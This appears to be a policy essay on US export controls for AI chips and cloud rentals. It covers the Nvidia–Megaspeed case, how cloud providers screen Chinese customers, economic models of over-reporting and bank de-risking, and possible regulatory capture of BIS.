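Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in November 2026 that he had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Unnamed US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has confirmed this. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

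The relationship matters here because Nvidia's compliance staff had to judge Megaspeed, whose head, Alice Huang, was close to their own chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* that he had not disclosed the relationship. Even if he never interfered, anyone at Nvidia who knew about it might have hesitated to recommend dropping Megaspeed, and directors who did not know had no reason to give the decision to someone independent. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while Alice Huang was still running it, which is some evidence that the relationship did not protect the company, at least once the government was asking for records.

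Jensen Huang told Congress on December 1 that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists many things he did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made and why it had stopped selling. The committee's Republican majority wrote this list, and the head of a company as large as Nvidia would not normally know such details about one customer. But these gaps are harder to excuse after 27 days of preparation, and they make it hard to see why he was confident that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

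The committee's chairman accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. This is a politician's opinion, not a legal finding. The chief executive's memory would be only part of the evidence for such a finding, since other employees' knowledge can also count against the company.

By December 7, 2026, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed, Nvidia or either chief executive. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang. He said the department was looking into Nvidia "because of who they are and other companies that they deal with", and called the company a cooperative partner. He did not rule out later charges against anyone at Nvidia (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'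 but AG Blanche leaves open*). The department has charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

An Nvidia manager faces smuggling charges in Taiwan. According to *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026), the company told Taiwanese officials that it disagreed with the charges. A company may sincerely believe its employee is innocent, but a seller that helps enforce export controls has an obvious interest in the outcome when prosecutors accuse its staff.

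### Oracle and ByteDance

Cloud providers have often served Chinese customers openly. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2024 that ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis later identified ByteDance as a major customer for the data centers Oracle was using in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

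These rentals were generally legal at the time, because BIS did not treat renting chips as an export. Oracle knew who its customer was. Reporters and analysts publicized the arrangement but did not uncover a violation. Under the November 2026 rule, Oracle will need a license to keep supplying ByteDance in Malaysia above the new threshold, unless the work falls under the exemption for recommender systems.

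Losing ByteDance as a customer would cost Oracle money. In its 2024 annual report, Oracle warned investors that a ban on TikTok could reduce its revenue and profits if it could not quickly find other uses for the computing capacity TikTok had used. Since January 2026, Oracle has also owned 15 percent of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. If Oracle ever had to decide whether ByteDance was misusing rented chips, it would be judging a large customer that is also its business partner.

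Better customer checks would have made no difference here, because there was nothing to find. Critics who call this a failure of private enforcement are actually objecting to the rule Oracle had to follow.

### Chinese customers of Amazon and Microsoft

Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese public tenders and found in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon as the provider but bought through Chinese intermediaries.

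Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, which is less than Amazon usually charged, this would pay for eight H100s for about ten weeks. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, also from a local reseller. Both purchases were far smaller than the 760 H100s that would reach the threshold today.

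An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China made a much larger request, for 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 20 million, well above the 12 million in the new rule. The contract went to a Chinese operator, and the tender documents did not name the cloud provider behind it, so the request is not evidence that an American company supplied the chips.

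Renting to these organizations was not generally illegal either, and Amazon said that it complied with all applicable laws. It is hard to tell what Amazon knew. Its records might have shown only the intermediary. It could have found the final customers as Reuters did, by reading documents on public websites, but no law required it to look. Reuters apparently found more information about Amazon's indirect customers this way than Amazon regularly gave the government.

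### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft accepted a much more formal role as a custodian in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China had asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42.

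In return for Microsoft's money and technology, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules and limit its use of Microsoft's products. Both governments took part in the negotiations, but Smith told Reuters that Microsoft would enforce the agreement, by seeking financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London.

Microsoft needed licenses to send advanced chips to the Emirates, so the government had more control than it did over Oracle's rentals. One license in late 2024 required Microsoft to keep anyone who worked for an organization headquartered in China out of the data center. Microsoft later announced that it had received licenses for chips equivalent to about 21,500 A100s under President Biden, and for another 60,400 under President Trump. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, the chips total about 410 million TPP, or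 34 times the new threshold for rentals to restricted companies.

Microsoft has reasons both to report and to conceal a breach by G42. Accusing G42 of breaking its promises would damage a company that Microsoft partly owns, along with an investment program in the Emirates that Microsoft expects to reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. But Microsoft also needs the US government to keep approving chips, and would probably lose those approvals if it had hidden a breach. This reason to be honest would be weaker for a provider that needed no more licenses.

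In this case officials and members of Congress raised the concerns before most of the chips arrived, and the threat of losing American technology seems to have changed G42's behavior. G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its investments in Chinese companies. It is much harder to judge how well Microsoft has policed the agreement since, because Microsoft did not publish the text when it announced the deal. Microsoft's influence may have declined since November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips directly.

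### Microsoft's sales in Russia

Microsoft broke the law in an earlier case involving software, not AI chips. In April 2023 it agreed to pay more than $3.3 million to BIS and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that enforces sanctions. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, in which Microsoft supplied about $12 million of software and services to sanctioned people or places. Most were in Russia or Crimea, and the rest in Cuba, Iran and Syria. BIS's part of the case concerned Russian organizations on the Entity List.

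Microsoft made many of these sales through resellers, who found the customers and did not always tell Microsoft who the customers were. Even when Microsoft had the right information, its screening software could miss names in Cyrillic letters, did not reliably recognize companies that belonged to sanctioned owners, and failed to combine facts held in separate databases. A cloud provider trying to identify a customer's ultimate parent could easily make the same mistakes.

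After Microsoft's compliance staff correctly rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian company, employees in Russia who wanted the sale used a false name for the subsidiary and got its orders approved. OFAC did not find that managers in the United States had known about this.

Microsoft found the violations in its own review and reported them to both agencies. OFAC could have imposed a penalty of more than $400 million but settled on a smaller one, mainly because Microsoft had come forward and the violations were not, in OFAC's view, egregious. Microsoft paid penalties equal to about 27 percent of the value of the sales. It also fired or disciplined employees and improved its screening. The case is good evidence that a large provider will sometimes look for its own violations and report them. But the sales were tiny for Microsoft, and a company that found it had been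 illegally serving a $50 million customer would have more to lose by reporting it.

### Providers that turned customers away

Some cloud providers have given up revenue by refusing business that the law allowed. The Information's 2024 report on ByteDance described smaller American providers that had declined to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies because they thought it would violate the spirit of the controls. Some may instead have expected the rules to become stricter.

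Anthropic, which sells access to AI models rather than chips, went further in September 2025. It refused to serve any company majority-owned by businesses in China or certain other countries, wherever that company operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and had long supported chip controls, so the refusal also served some of its own interests.

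Some customers got access even after being refused. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models, and it named the companies without waiting for the government to ask. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and described what the hackers had been doing. In both cases the companies had their own commercial or security reasons to act.

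Publicity also led Microsoft to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft said it had confirmed parts of the report from its business records, without reading the customer's data. The case did not involve export controls, but it shows how much a provider can learn from its own records when it has a reason to look.

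### What the scandals leave out

The number of scandals is a poor guide to how often a provider fails, because it depends on the provider's size as well as its care. Suppose that two providers each receive 20 applications from restricted companies. The careful provider refuses 18 and serves two, while the careless one serves all 20. If reporters uncover one violation in 20, the careless provider can expect one scandal and the careful provider a tenth of one. But a provider that is equally careful and ten times as large can expect as many scandals as the careless one. Microsoft and Amazon appear in the news partly because they have so many customers.

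Refusals rarely become public, because providers do not have to report them and gain little by announcing them. The public knows about the smaller providers that turned down Chinese customers in 2024 only because a reporter asked.

The best-hidden customers do not appear in the record either. ByteDance rented under its own name, and the Chinese universities published their tenders. Even Megaspeed was large enough for investigators in two countries to notice. A front company that rents 800 chips, pays on time and has plausible owners would probably go unnoticed. The known cases could therefore understate how well providers refuse obvious customers and overstate how well they detect hidden ones.

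The $12 million in apparent violations from Microsoft's sales in Russia was about 0.002 percent of the company's revenue over the same years. But that figure includes only the sales Microsoft found when it searched for violations, using screening records that had already failed to flag them once.

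## Too many reports and too many refusals

A heavier penalty for serving restricted customers gives a company more reason to look for them, but also a reason to report or refuse customers who have probably done nothing wrong. American financial companies now file almost five million suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year, and large international banks have cut off many smaller banks in poorer countries because checking them cost too much.

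### Why more reports can carry less information

Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how a government can get less information by punishing banks more. In his model, the government wants to find money laundering among a bank's transfers. The bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an impression of whether the transfer is criminal. That impression is right more often than wrong, but the bank can't pass on everything behind it. It can only report the transfer or stay silent, and nobody can reconstruct later what the bank knew at the time.

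The government therefore cannot punish the bank for misjudging a signal. It fines the bank only when it proves that an unreported transfer was laundering. The only downside of a useless report for the bank is the work of writing it.

Suppose there are 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and the bank's signal about each transfer is right 80 percent of the time. The bank gets an alarming signal about 80 of the criminal transfers and 180 of the lawful ones. If it reports those 260, about 31 percent of the reported transfers are laundering, compared with less than 3 percent of the other 740. If the government investigates 185 transfers, then on Takáts's assumptions about costs, it does best to investigate 57 percent of the reported transfers and 5 percent of the rest, which catches about 47 launderers.

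If the bank doesn't report a transfer that looks innocent, its chance of a fine is 1 in 740. But if a report costs $100, the bank saves money by reporting even these transfers once the fine exceeds $74,000. It then reports all 1,000 transfers, and the government knows no more about which to investigate than if the bank had reported none.

A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 a transfer, the bank will monitor and report as the government wants only if the fine is at least $19,000.

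| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $5,000 | Does not monitor or report | 18 or 19 |
| $19,000 to $74,000 | Reports only alarming transfers | About 47 |
| Above $74,000 | Reports everything | 18 or 19 |

With a fine between $5,000 and $19,000, the model has no simple stable outcome. If the bank monitors, the government investigates fewer unreported transfers, so the fine is no longer enough to make the bank keep monitoring. A fine above $74,000 is worse than no fine, because the government catches no more launderers and the bank wastes $150 on every transfer.

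Takáts therefore favored limited fines, sometimes combined with a charge for each report. If software cut the cost of writing a report from $100 to $10, no fine would work, because the bank would report everything once the fine passed $7,400 but would not monitor properly unless the fine exceeded about $13,000. A charge of $90 per report would restore the original range of workable fines. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the charge is only meant to discourage each bank from filing reports that make other reports less noticeable.

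Takáts's model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government would investigate a more harmful crime more often, so failing to report it would be more likely to lead to a fine. If the government investigated 7.5 percent of unreported transfers instead of 5 percent, the highest safe fine would fall from $74,000 to about $49,000. He thought that the Patriot Act, which strengthened penalties after the attacks of September 11, 2001, might have backfired for this reason.

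### What happened when banks reported more

In an earlier version of the paper, Takáts (2006) compared the model with American data. Fines and restitution for money laundering increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed many more reports. Prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but the evidence is weak. Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. FinCEN also did not begin fining banks for failing to file reports until 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked.

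Better evidence comes from Italy, and most of it goes against him. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) found that banks filed more reports after an inspection and that many of the additional reports were useful to investigators. A working-paper version, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), used data on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which inspectors visited 325. It compared inspected banks with similar uninspected banks and estimated that an inspection increased reporting by about 18 percent.

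Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report itself, so the researchers did not have to rely on the banks' own assessments. Before an inspection, the average bank filed 22 reports a quarter, of which the unit rated 12 as high-risk. Afterward it filed 40, of which 19 were high-risk. These raw averages don't account for differences between banks, but they show that the number of high-risk reports can rise while their share of all reports falls slightly.

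The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections, so they had some interest in finding that inspections work. Takáts could also still be right about very large fines, because inspections are different. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to a disciplinary step, but this could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. Inspectors can also teach a bank to recognize suspicious transfers, which a fine alone does not do.

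American reporting has continued to grow. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | SARs filed |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million |

Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total, 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8 percent from 2024. The different dates can hardly explain a gap of 700,000, but both sources show growth. Some of that growth could reflect more fraud rather than more caution.

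Banks often complain that hardly anyone uses the reports. The 4 percent figure mentioned earlier comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 of its members. The institute lobbies for large banks. The figure is the median share of SARs that led law enforcement to follow up with the bank, among banks that track this. An investigator who finds what she needs in a report has no reason to contact the bank, so the figure probably understates how many reports investigators use.

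Figures from the tax authority's criminal investigators suggest that reports help more often after an investigation has begun. According to FinCEN, only 11.7 percent of the cases these investigators opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report from a financial company, but in 88.6 percent the main subject already appeared in at least one such report. The Cato Institute (2026), which is critical of these reporting laws, cites the 11.7 percent as evidence that the reports are losing value but ignores the 88.6 percent, which suggests the opposite.

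The 88.6 percent figure calls for some caution too, because a match doesn't prove that the report helped. FinCEN also received 21.5 million automatic reports of large cash transactions that year, so a suspect who runs a cash business will often appear in its database even if nobody had suspected him before.

Authorized agencies searched the database almost 64 million times in fiscal 2025. This weakens the crying-wolf argument, because an agent who searches for a suspect's name loses little if the database also contains a million useless reports about other people. Analysts can also combine reports that nobody followed up individually, as FinCEN did with 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 to find patterns in suspected human smuggling. Excessive reporting does more harm when someone has to read reports as they arrive and decide which to pursue.

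Nobody can say with much confidence how useful the reports are overall. FinCEN surveys the people who search its database, and about 90 percent of those who answered in 2025 said that it helped them find new leads. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found response rates of only 2 to 10 percent in earlier years, and people who find the database useful may be more likely to answer. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) says that the government lacks complete data on the results of its money laundering investigations. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports were worth writing because agencies mostly do not record how they use them.

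It is also unclear whether banks need an extra charge to discourage them from filing. FinCEN estimates that a suspicious activity report takes about two hours, while the Bank Policy Institute estimates 21, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. If the institute is right, the time each report takes may already discourage them.

### Customers that banks stopped serving

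A frightened bank can also drop the customer. De-risking means dropping whole groups of customers or countries to avoid the cost and legal risk of checking them one by one. The best evidence of harm from de-risking concerns correspondent banks, which make international payments for smaller banks. When a Bosnian furniture maker sells to a German customer, for example, its local bank may have no account at the customer's bank, so the payment has to go through a correspondent that deals with both.

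In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for violating American sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran, having set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs. Other correspondent banks concluded that mistakes had become much more expensive, and many ended relationships that earned them little. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 91 smaller banks in 28 economies about why correspondents had withdrawn. The most common reason, given by 37 percent, was that the business no longer justified the cost of the additional checks. Another 32 percent cited stricter enforcement, and only 3 percent said their customers wanted the service less.

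The researchers studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They compared firms in places where a local bank branch had lost a correspondent with similar firms in places where no branch had yet lost one. Two years after the loss, the affected firms' export revenue was 53 percent lower than the comparison group's, partly because some had stopped exporting. They sold somewhat more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports, and after four years they employed about 12 percent fewer people. A newer version of the study, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms closed.

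These effects are very large, but correspondents did not drop banks at random. The researchers' main method found no significant difference in export trends before the withdrawals, although a second method found small differences. The study shows that most of the cost fell on firms that nobody had accused of anything. It did not measure how much money laundering the withdrawals prevented, so it cannot show whether the stricter enforcement was worthwhile.

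Correspondent banks have not returned in large numbers. Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reports that the number of active correspondents has fallen 22 percent since 2011. Borchert and colleagues found that payments now pass through longer chains of banks, which probably makes it harder for any one bank to see who is paying whom.

### What cloud providers might do

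The November 2026 rule on renting out chips is only weeks old, so nobody has measured whether it makes cloud providers refuse too many customers. The experience of banks can only suggest how that might happen.

A provider that cannot tell which Malaysian companies have hidden Chinese parents might refuse to rent large clusters to any Malaysian company. A lawful customer could then go to a reseller, and the provider that owned the chips would know even less about who was using them.

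Other providers might ask for ownership papers that small customers cannot supply. Banks generally look only for owners of 25 percent or more, but providers have to ask about smaller stakes too. Suppose three investment funds own part of a Singapore startup. The startup may not know who invested in the funds, and the funds may have promised their investors confidentiality. A large company could have its lawyers negotiate a solution, but the startup might lose the contract.

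The earlier example of a provider's choice shows why small customers are the most exposed to refusal. In that example, the government caught a tenth of violations, and a check that found half of the restricted customers was profitable only if the penalty exceeded $700 million. A customer that passes this check still has about a 1 percent chance of being restricted, so at that penalty, serving it has an expected cost of $0.7 million. This is enough for the provider to refuse a customer that brings in less profit than that. But the penalty would have to reach about $50 billion before the provider refused a customer that brings in $50 million of profit and has passed the check.

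But at the profit rates used earlier, a customer renting 100 H100s for a year would earn the provider only about $0.4 million in profit. If the same penalty applied, the provider would do better to refuse this customer, even though the customer is almost certainly lawful. The threshold in section 744.24 protects most small customers from being refused for this reason, because 100 chips is far below it. They would lose much of that protection if BIS added up the chips that unrelated restricted companies rent from the same provider. Any small customer with unclear owners could then push the provider over the threshold.

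Over-reporting seems less likely than over-refusal for now. Providers tell BIS about doubtful customers mainly by applying for licenses. An application may leave chips idle or send the customer to a competitor while BIS decides, which discourages unnecessary applications much as Takáts's charge would. If Congress let providers file a confidential report and keep the customer, as banks can, a report would cost them very little, and many would probably report anyone with a complicated ownership structure.

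Even then, the small number of large customers would help. If ten providers each had 500 customers above the threshold and reported each one four times a year, BIS would receive 20,000 reports, compared with FinCEN's 4.8 million. At two hours each, about 20 full-time employees could read them all. These reports would also be more useful than the ones in Takáts's model, where the government can investigate any transfer whether or not the bank reports it. BIS has no list of cloud customers to investigate, so it would learn something new even from indiscriminate reports.

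A provider with a few large customers can also examine each one more carefully. In Takáts's model, a more accurate signal leaves more room for error in setting the fine. If the bank in the example were right 95 percent of the time instead of 80, the highest safe fine would be about 25 times the lowest instead of four times. A provider whose staff visit a customer's offices and study its accounts might reach that accuracy, though perhaps not with a well-prepared front company.

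A hyperscaler may still be too cautious, because it has more at stake than the fine. It might refuse a questionable customer that a small operator with much less to lose would accept. Refusals by the most careful providers could therefore move the riskiest customers to companies less able to vet them.

The number of customers to check will also grow if BIS leaves its threshold unchanged while chips improve. It takes about 330 of Nvidia's B200s to reach the threshold today, but 33 chips would be enough if each were ten times as powerful. Inflation has had a similar effect on cash reports. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972, and it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that adjusting it would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's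 search portal to open only about 5 percent of the cash reports that banks and other businesses filed between 2014 and 2023.

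## How the regulator can be captured

BIS sets the thresholds and definitions that decide when a cloud provider needs a license. If BIS doubled the threshold for rented computing power to 24,000,000 TPP, a provider could rent about 1,500 H100s to a Beijing company without a license. Providers and chip makers can therefore gain as much from getting the rules changed as from ignoring violations, and getting the rules changed is usually legal.

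### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule gives ten companies $100 million each and costs 100 million taxpayers $10 each. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company has far more reason to lobby for the rule than any taxpayer has to lobby against it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

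It is tempting to apply this backward and call any rule that benefits an industry captured. But a good rule can also make someone rich. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss asked for more evidence. Someone who alleges capture should

- say what the public interest is, in terms that others can dispute;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest; and
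- show that the industry tried to bring this about, and plausibly succeeded.

This test for capture is demanding, and a bad policy may not meet it. Officials also make mistakes, run out of money and pursue other goals without any company influencing them.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished Stigler's kind of capture, in which an industry uses regulation to keep rivals out, from "corrosive" capture, in which it weakens regulation that costs it money. An exemption for American cloud providers could do both.

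### Information, jobs, lobbying and staff

BIS depends on the companies it regulates for much of its technical knowledge. Its technical advisory committees consist largely of people from industry, because they know the products. In October 2022 BIS restricted powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but could do much the same calculations. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from its rule. This is evidence that BIS knew less than Nvidia, but not that it was captured, because Nvidia found a gap in the rule rather than persuading BIS to leave one.

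The TPP measure has a similar weakness. BIS asks for a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which its manufacturer is best placed to calculate. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, wrote that in practice an H100 runs at least 25 percent slower than its official speed. They expected the export rules to give chip makers a reason to stop exaggerating. If Nvidia could justify a figure 25 percent lower, a restricted company could rent about 1,010 H100s below the threshold instead of about 760, without any change to the chips. BIS would need its own engineers to dispute that figure.

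People also move between the agency and the companies' advisers. Jeffrey Kessler was a partner at the law firm WilmerHale before he became head of BIS. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, went on to advise companies on export controls at the law firm Akin. Such movement makes sense because few other people understand the rules.

Research on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes officials lenient is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents were of lower quality. An officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deciding on an export license is in much the same position as a patent examiner. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement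 was strict, which suggests that strict rules make a regulator's expertise more valuable. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of BIS.

In 2024 Amazon spent about $19 million on federal lobbying, Google's parent company about $15 million and Microsoft about $10 million. Nvidia spent only $640,000 that year but several million dollars in 2025, as chip controls became a larger threat to its sales. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, including taxes and privacy, and companies don't have to say how much they spent on export controls.

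Chip makers and cloud providers also want different things. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Amazon and Microsoft supported it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. Disagreements like this let officials check each company's claims against those of its rivals, although no company pays lobbyists to represent the wider public.

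BIS may also be too small to check what companies say. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million, and it has had between 500 and 600 employees in recent years. Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year was $215.94 billion (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*), so Nvidia takes in as much as BIS's annual budget in less than ten hours. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia, where many of the suspected diversions took place.

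The agency has lost experienced people too. Matthew Borman, who had helped run export controls for decades, left in early 2025, reportedly under pressure from the new administration. That August, Reuters reported that thousands of license applications were stuck and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

An understaffed agency is easier to mislead, but understaffing would be evidence of capture only if the industry had worked to keep the agency small. The licensing backlog hurt exporters, including Nvidia. Most companies waiting for a license would like BIS to have more licensing officers, though they may be less supportive of adding inspectors.

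After the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS took about a year to confirm that companies still needed a license to ship advanced chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. This may have been a serious lapse, though it is unclear how many chips were shipped in that time, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Any shipments the delay allowed went against the purpose of the controls. The companies had campaigned against the Diffusion Rule as a whole, but no evidence has emerged that they asked for confusion about the license requirement.

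### Who wanted the American exemption

The November 2026 rule lets American companies receive advanced chips in five countries without the license their foreign competitors need. Gayed, an investment writer who approves of the change, says the new rules explicitly favor American companies in some of the world's fastest-growing cloud markets.

Such preferences are older than this rule. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered general permission to companies that met certain conditions, and Patel and colleagues called the result "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They showed in detail that the large American providers would gain, because these companies already kept enough of their computing power in the United States and allied countries to qualify, while operators in Malaysia or Brazil faced quotas. But this doesn't establish that the companies caused the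 rule to favor them.

The companies' public behavior complicates the accusation. The limits on how many chips could go to countries outside the closest allies restricted Microsoft, and in February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to remove them. He wanted to keep the security standards, which may have helped Microsoft because it could meet them more easily than a small competitor could.

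A July 2025 draft of the Commerce Department's rule for Malaysia and Thailand would have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips there without a license for a few months, according to w.media's *Malaysia, Thailand targeted for AI chip curbs over China concerns* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. This was meant to ease pressure on companies with large operations in those two countries. The final exemption has no time limit and leaves out companies from the friendly countries. A Japanese provider with a data center in Johor has the same practical difficulties as an American one, so easing pressure on business cannot fully explain the final version.

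Amazon and Microsoft came closest to publicly requesting an exemption when they supported the GAIN AI Act. A version of that bill would have let approved American companies send chips to their own data centers abroad without individual licenses, if they met conditions on security and ownership. The two companies probably wanted this kind of exemption, although they may have cared more about getting chips ahead of Chinese buyers. No public record yet connects either company to the exemption the administration adopted.

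The security argument for the exemption is that American companies are easier to punish, so it makes some sense for BIS to spend its limited staff time on foreign ones. An American provider in Malaysia may also win customers who would otherwise go to a Chinese one.

This argument is weak because the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its record. The Diffusion Rule at least required companies to meet security standards before they got general permission, and to keep no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one country outside the close allies. BIS describes the new exemption as conditional on "certain reporting requirements". A company founded in Texas last year appears to qualify as easily as Microsoft. Oracle, an American company, rented chips to ByteDance, the best-known Chinese customer in Johor.

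The exemption also removes a review by other departments. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy normally examine export license applications along with BIS and can object, but a shipment that needs no license has no application for them to review.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the case for capture is incomplete. The public interest is to keep advanced chips from restricted companies. An exemption without security conditions seems to depart from that interest somewhat, though a defender could reply that it frees BIS to look harder elsewhere. But the case lacks evidence that the industry caused the exemption. Industrial policy would produce the same result, since an administration that wants American companies to dominate foreign markets would have reason to favor them without being lobbied.

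Such evidence is unusually hard to get for export controls. Most agencies must publish a proposed rule and collect comments before it takes effect, so anyone can compare what companies requested with what they received. Congress exempted export controls from this requirement and from most court review. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising concerns about the new rule through trade associations as well as directly, which would make it harder to see which company wanted what.

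More evidence may appear in January 2027, when public comments close on the 19th and lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due on the 20th. The reports must name the agencies that lobbyists contacted, so they could show whether cloud providers approached the Treasury or the White House while officials were writing the rule. They would still reveal very little if a company listed the subject of its lobbying only as "export controls".

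### Why the Treasury wrote a Commerce rule

BIS announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Agencies often consult each other on rules, but they rarely say that someone else wrote them. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

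One explanation for the Treasury taking over is that the White House had lost confidence in the Commerce Department because it was too close to the industry, or at least too slow. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Some officials were also uneasy about contacts between Nvidia's general counsel and the head of BIS during the Megaspeed inquiry.

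President Trump offered a different reason for the delay over Megaspeed. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. If that is right, Commerce put a trade truce ahead of enforcing the controls. That could be a serious mistake without being capture, because the officials would have meant to help American diplomacy, though Nvidia may have benefited too.

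The Treasury also had its own reasons to be involved. Bessent has led trade talks with China, and the government issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. Officials negotiating with China would have wanted to control the rule's wording and timing.

Commerce may also have added the phrase to avoid blame. The rule angers some exporters and five foreign governments, and Commerce, which had argued against parts of it, might have wanted them to know who was responsible. This is speculation, but the wording is odd enough to need an explanation like this.

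The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive can only partly explain the rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* shows that a small group was already preparing one in August, well before he resigned. The scandal may have determined when the rule appeared and whose name went on it.

### The government's own financial interest

The government can have a conflict of interest even if no company has captured it. Since January 2026 it has collected a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, that pass through the United States on their way to customers in countries such as China.

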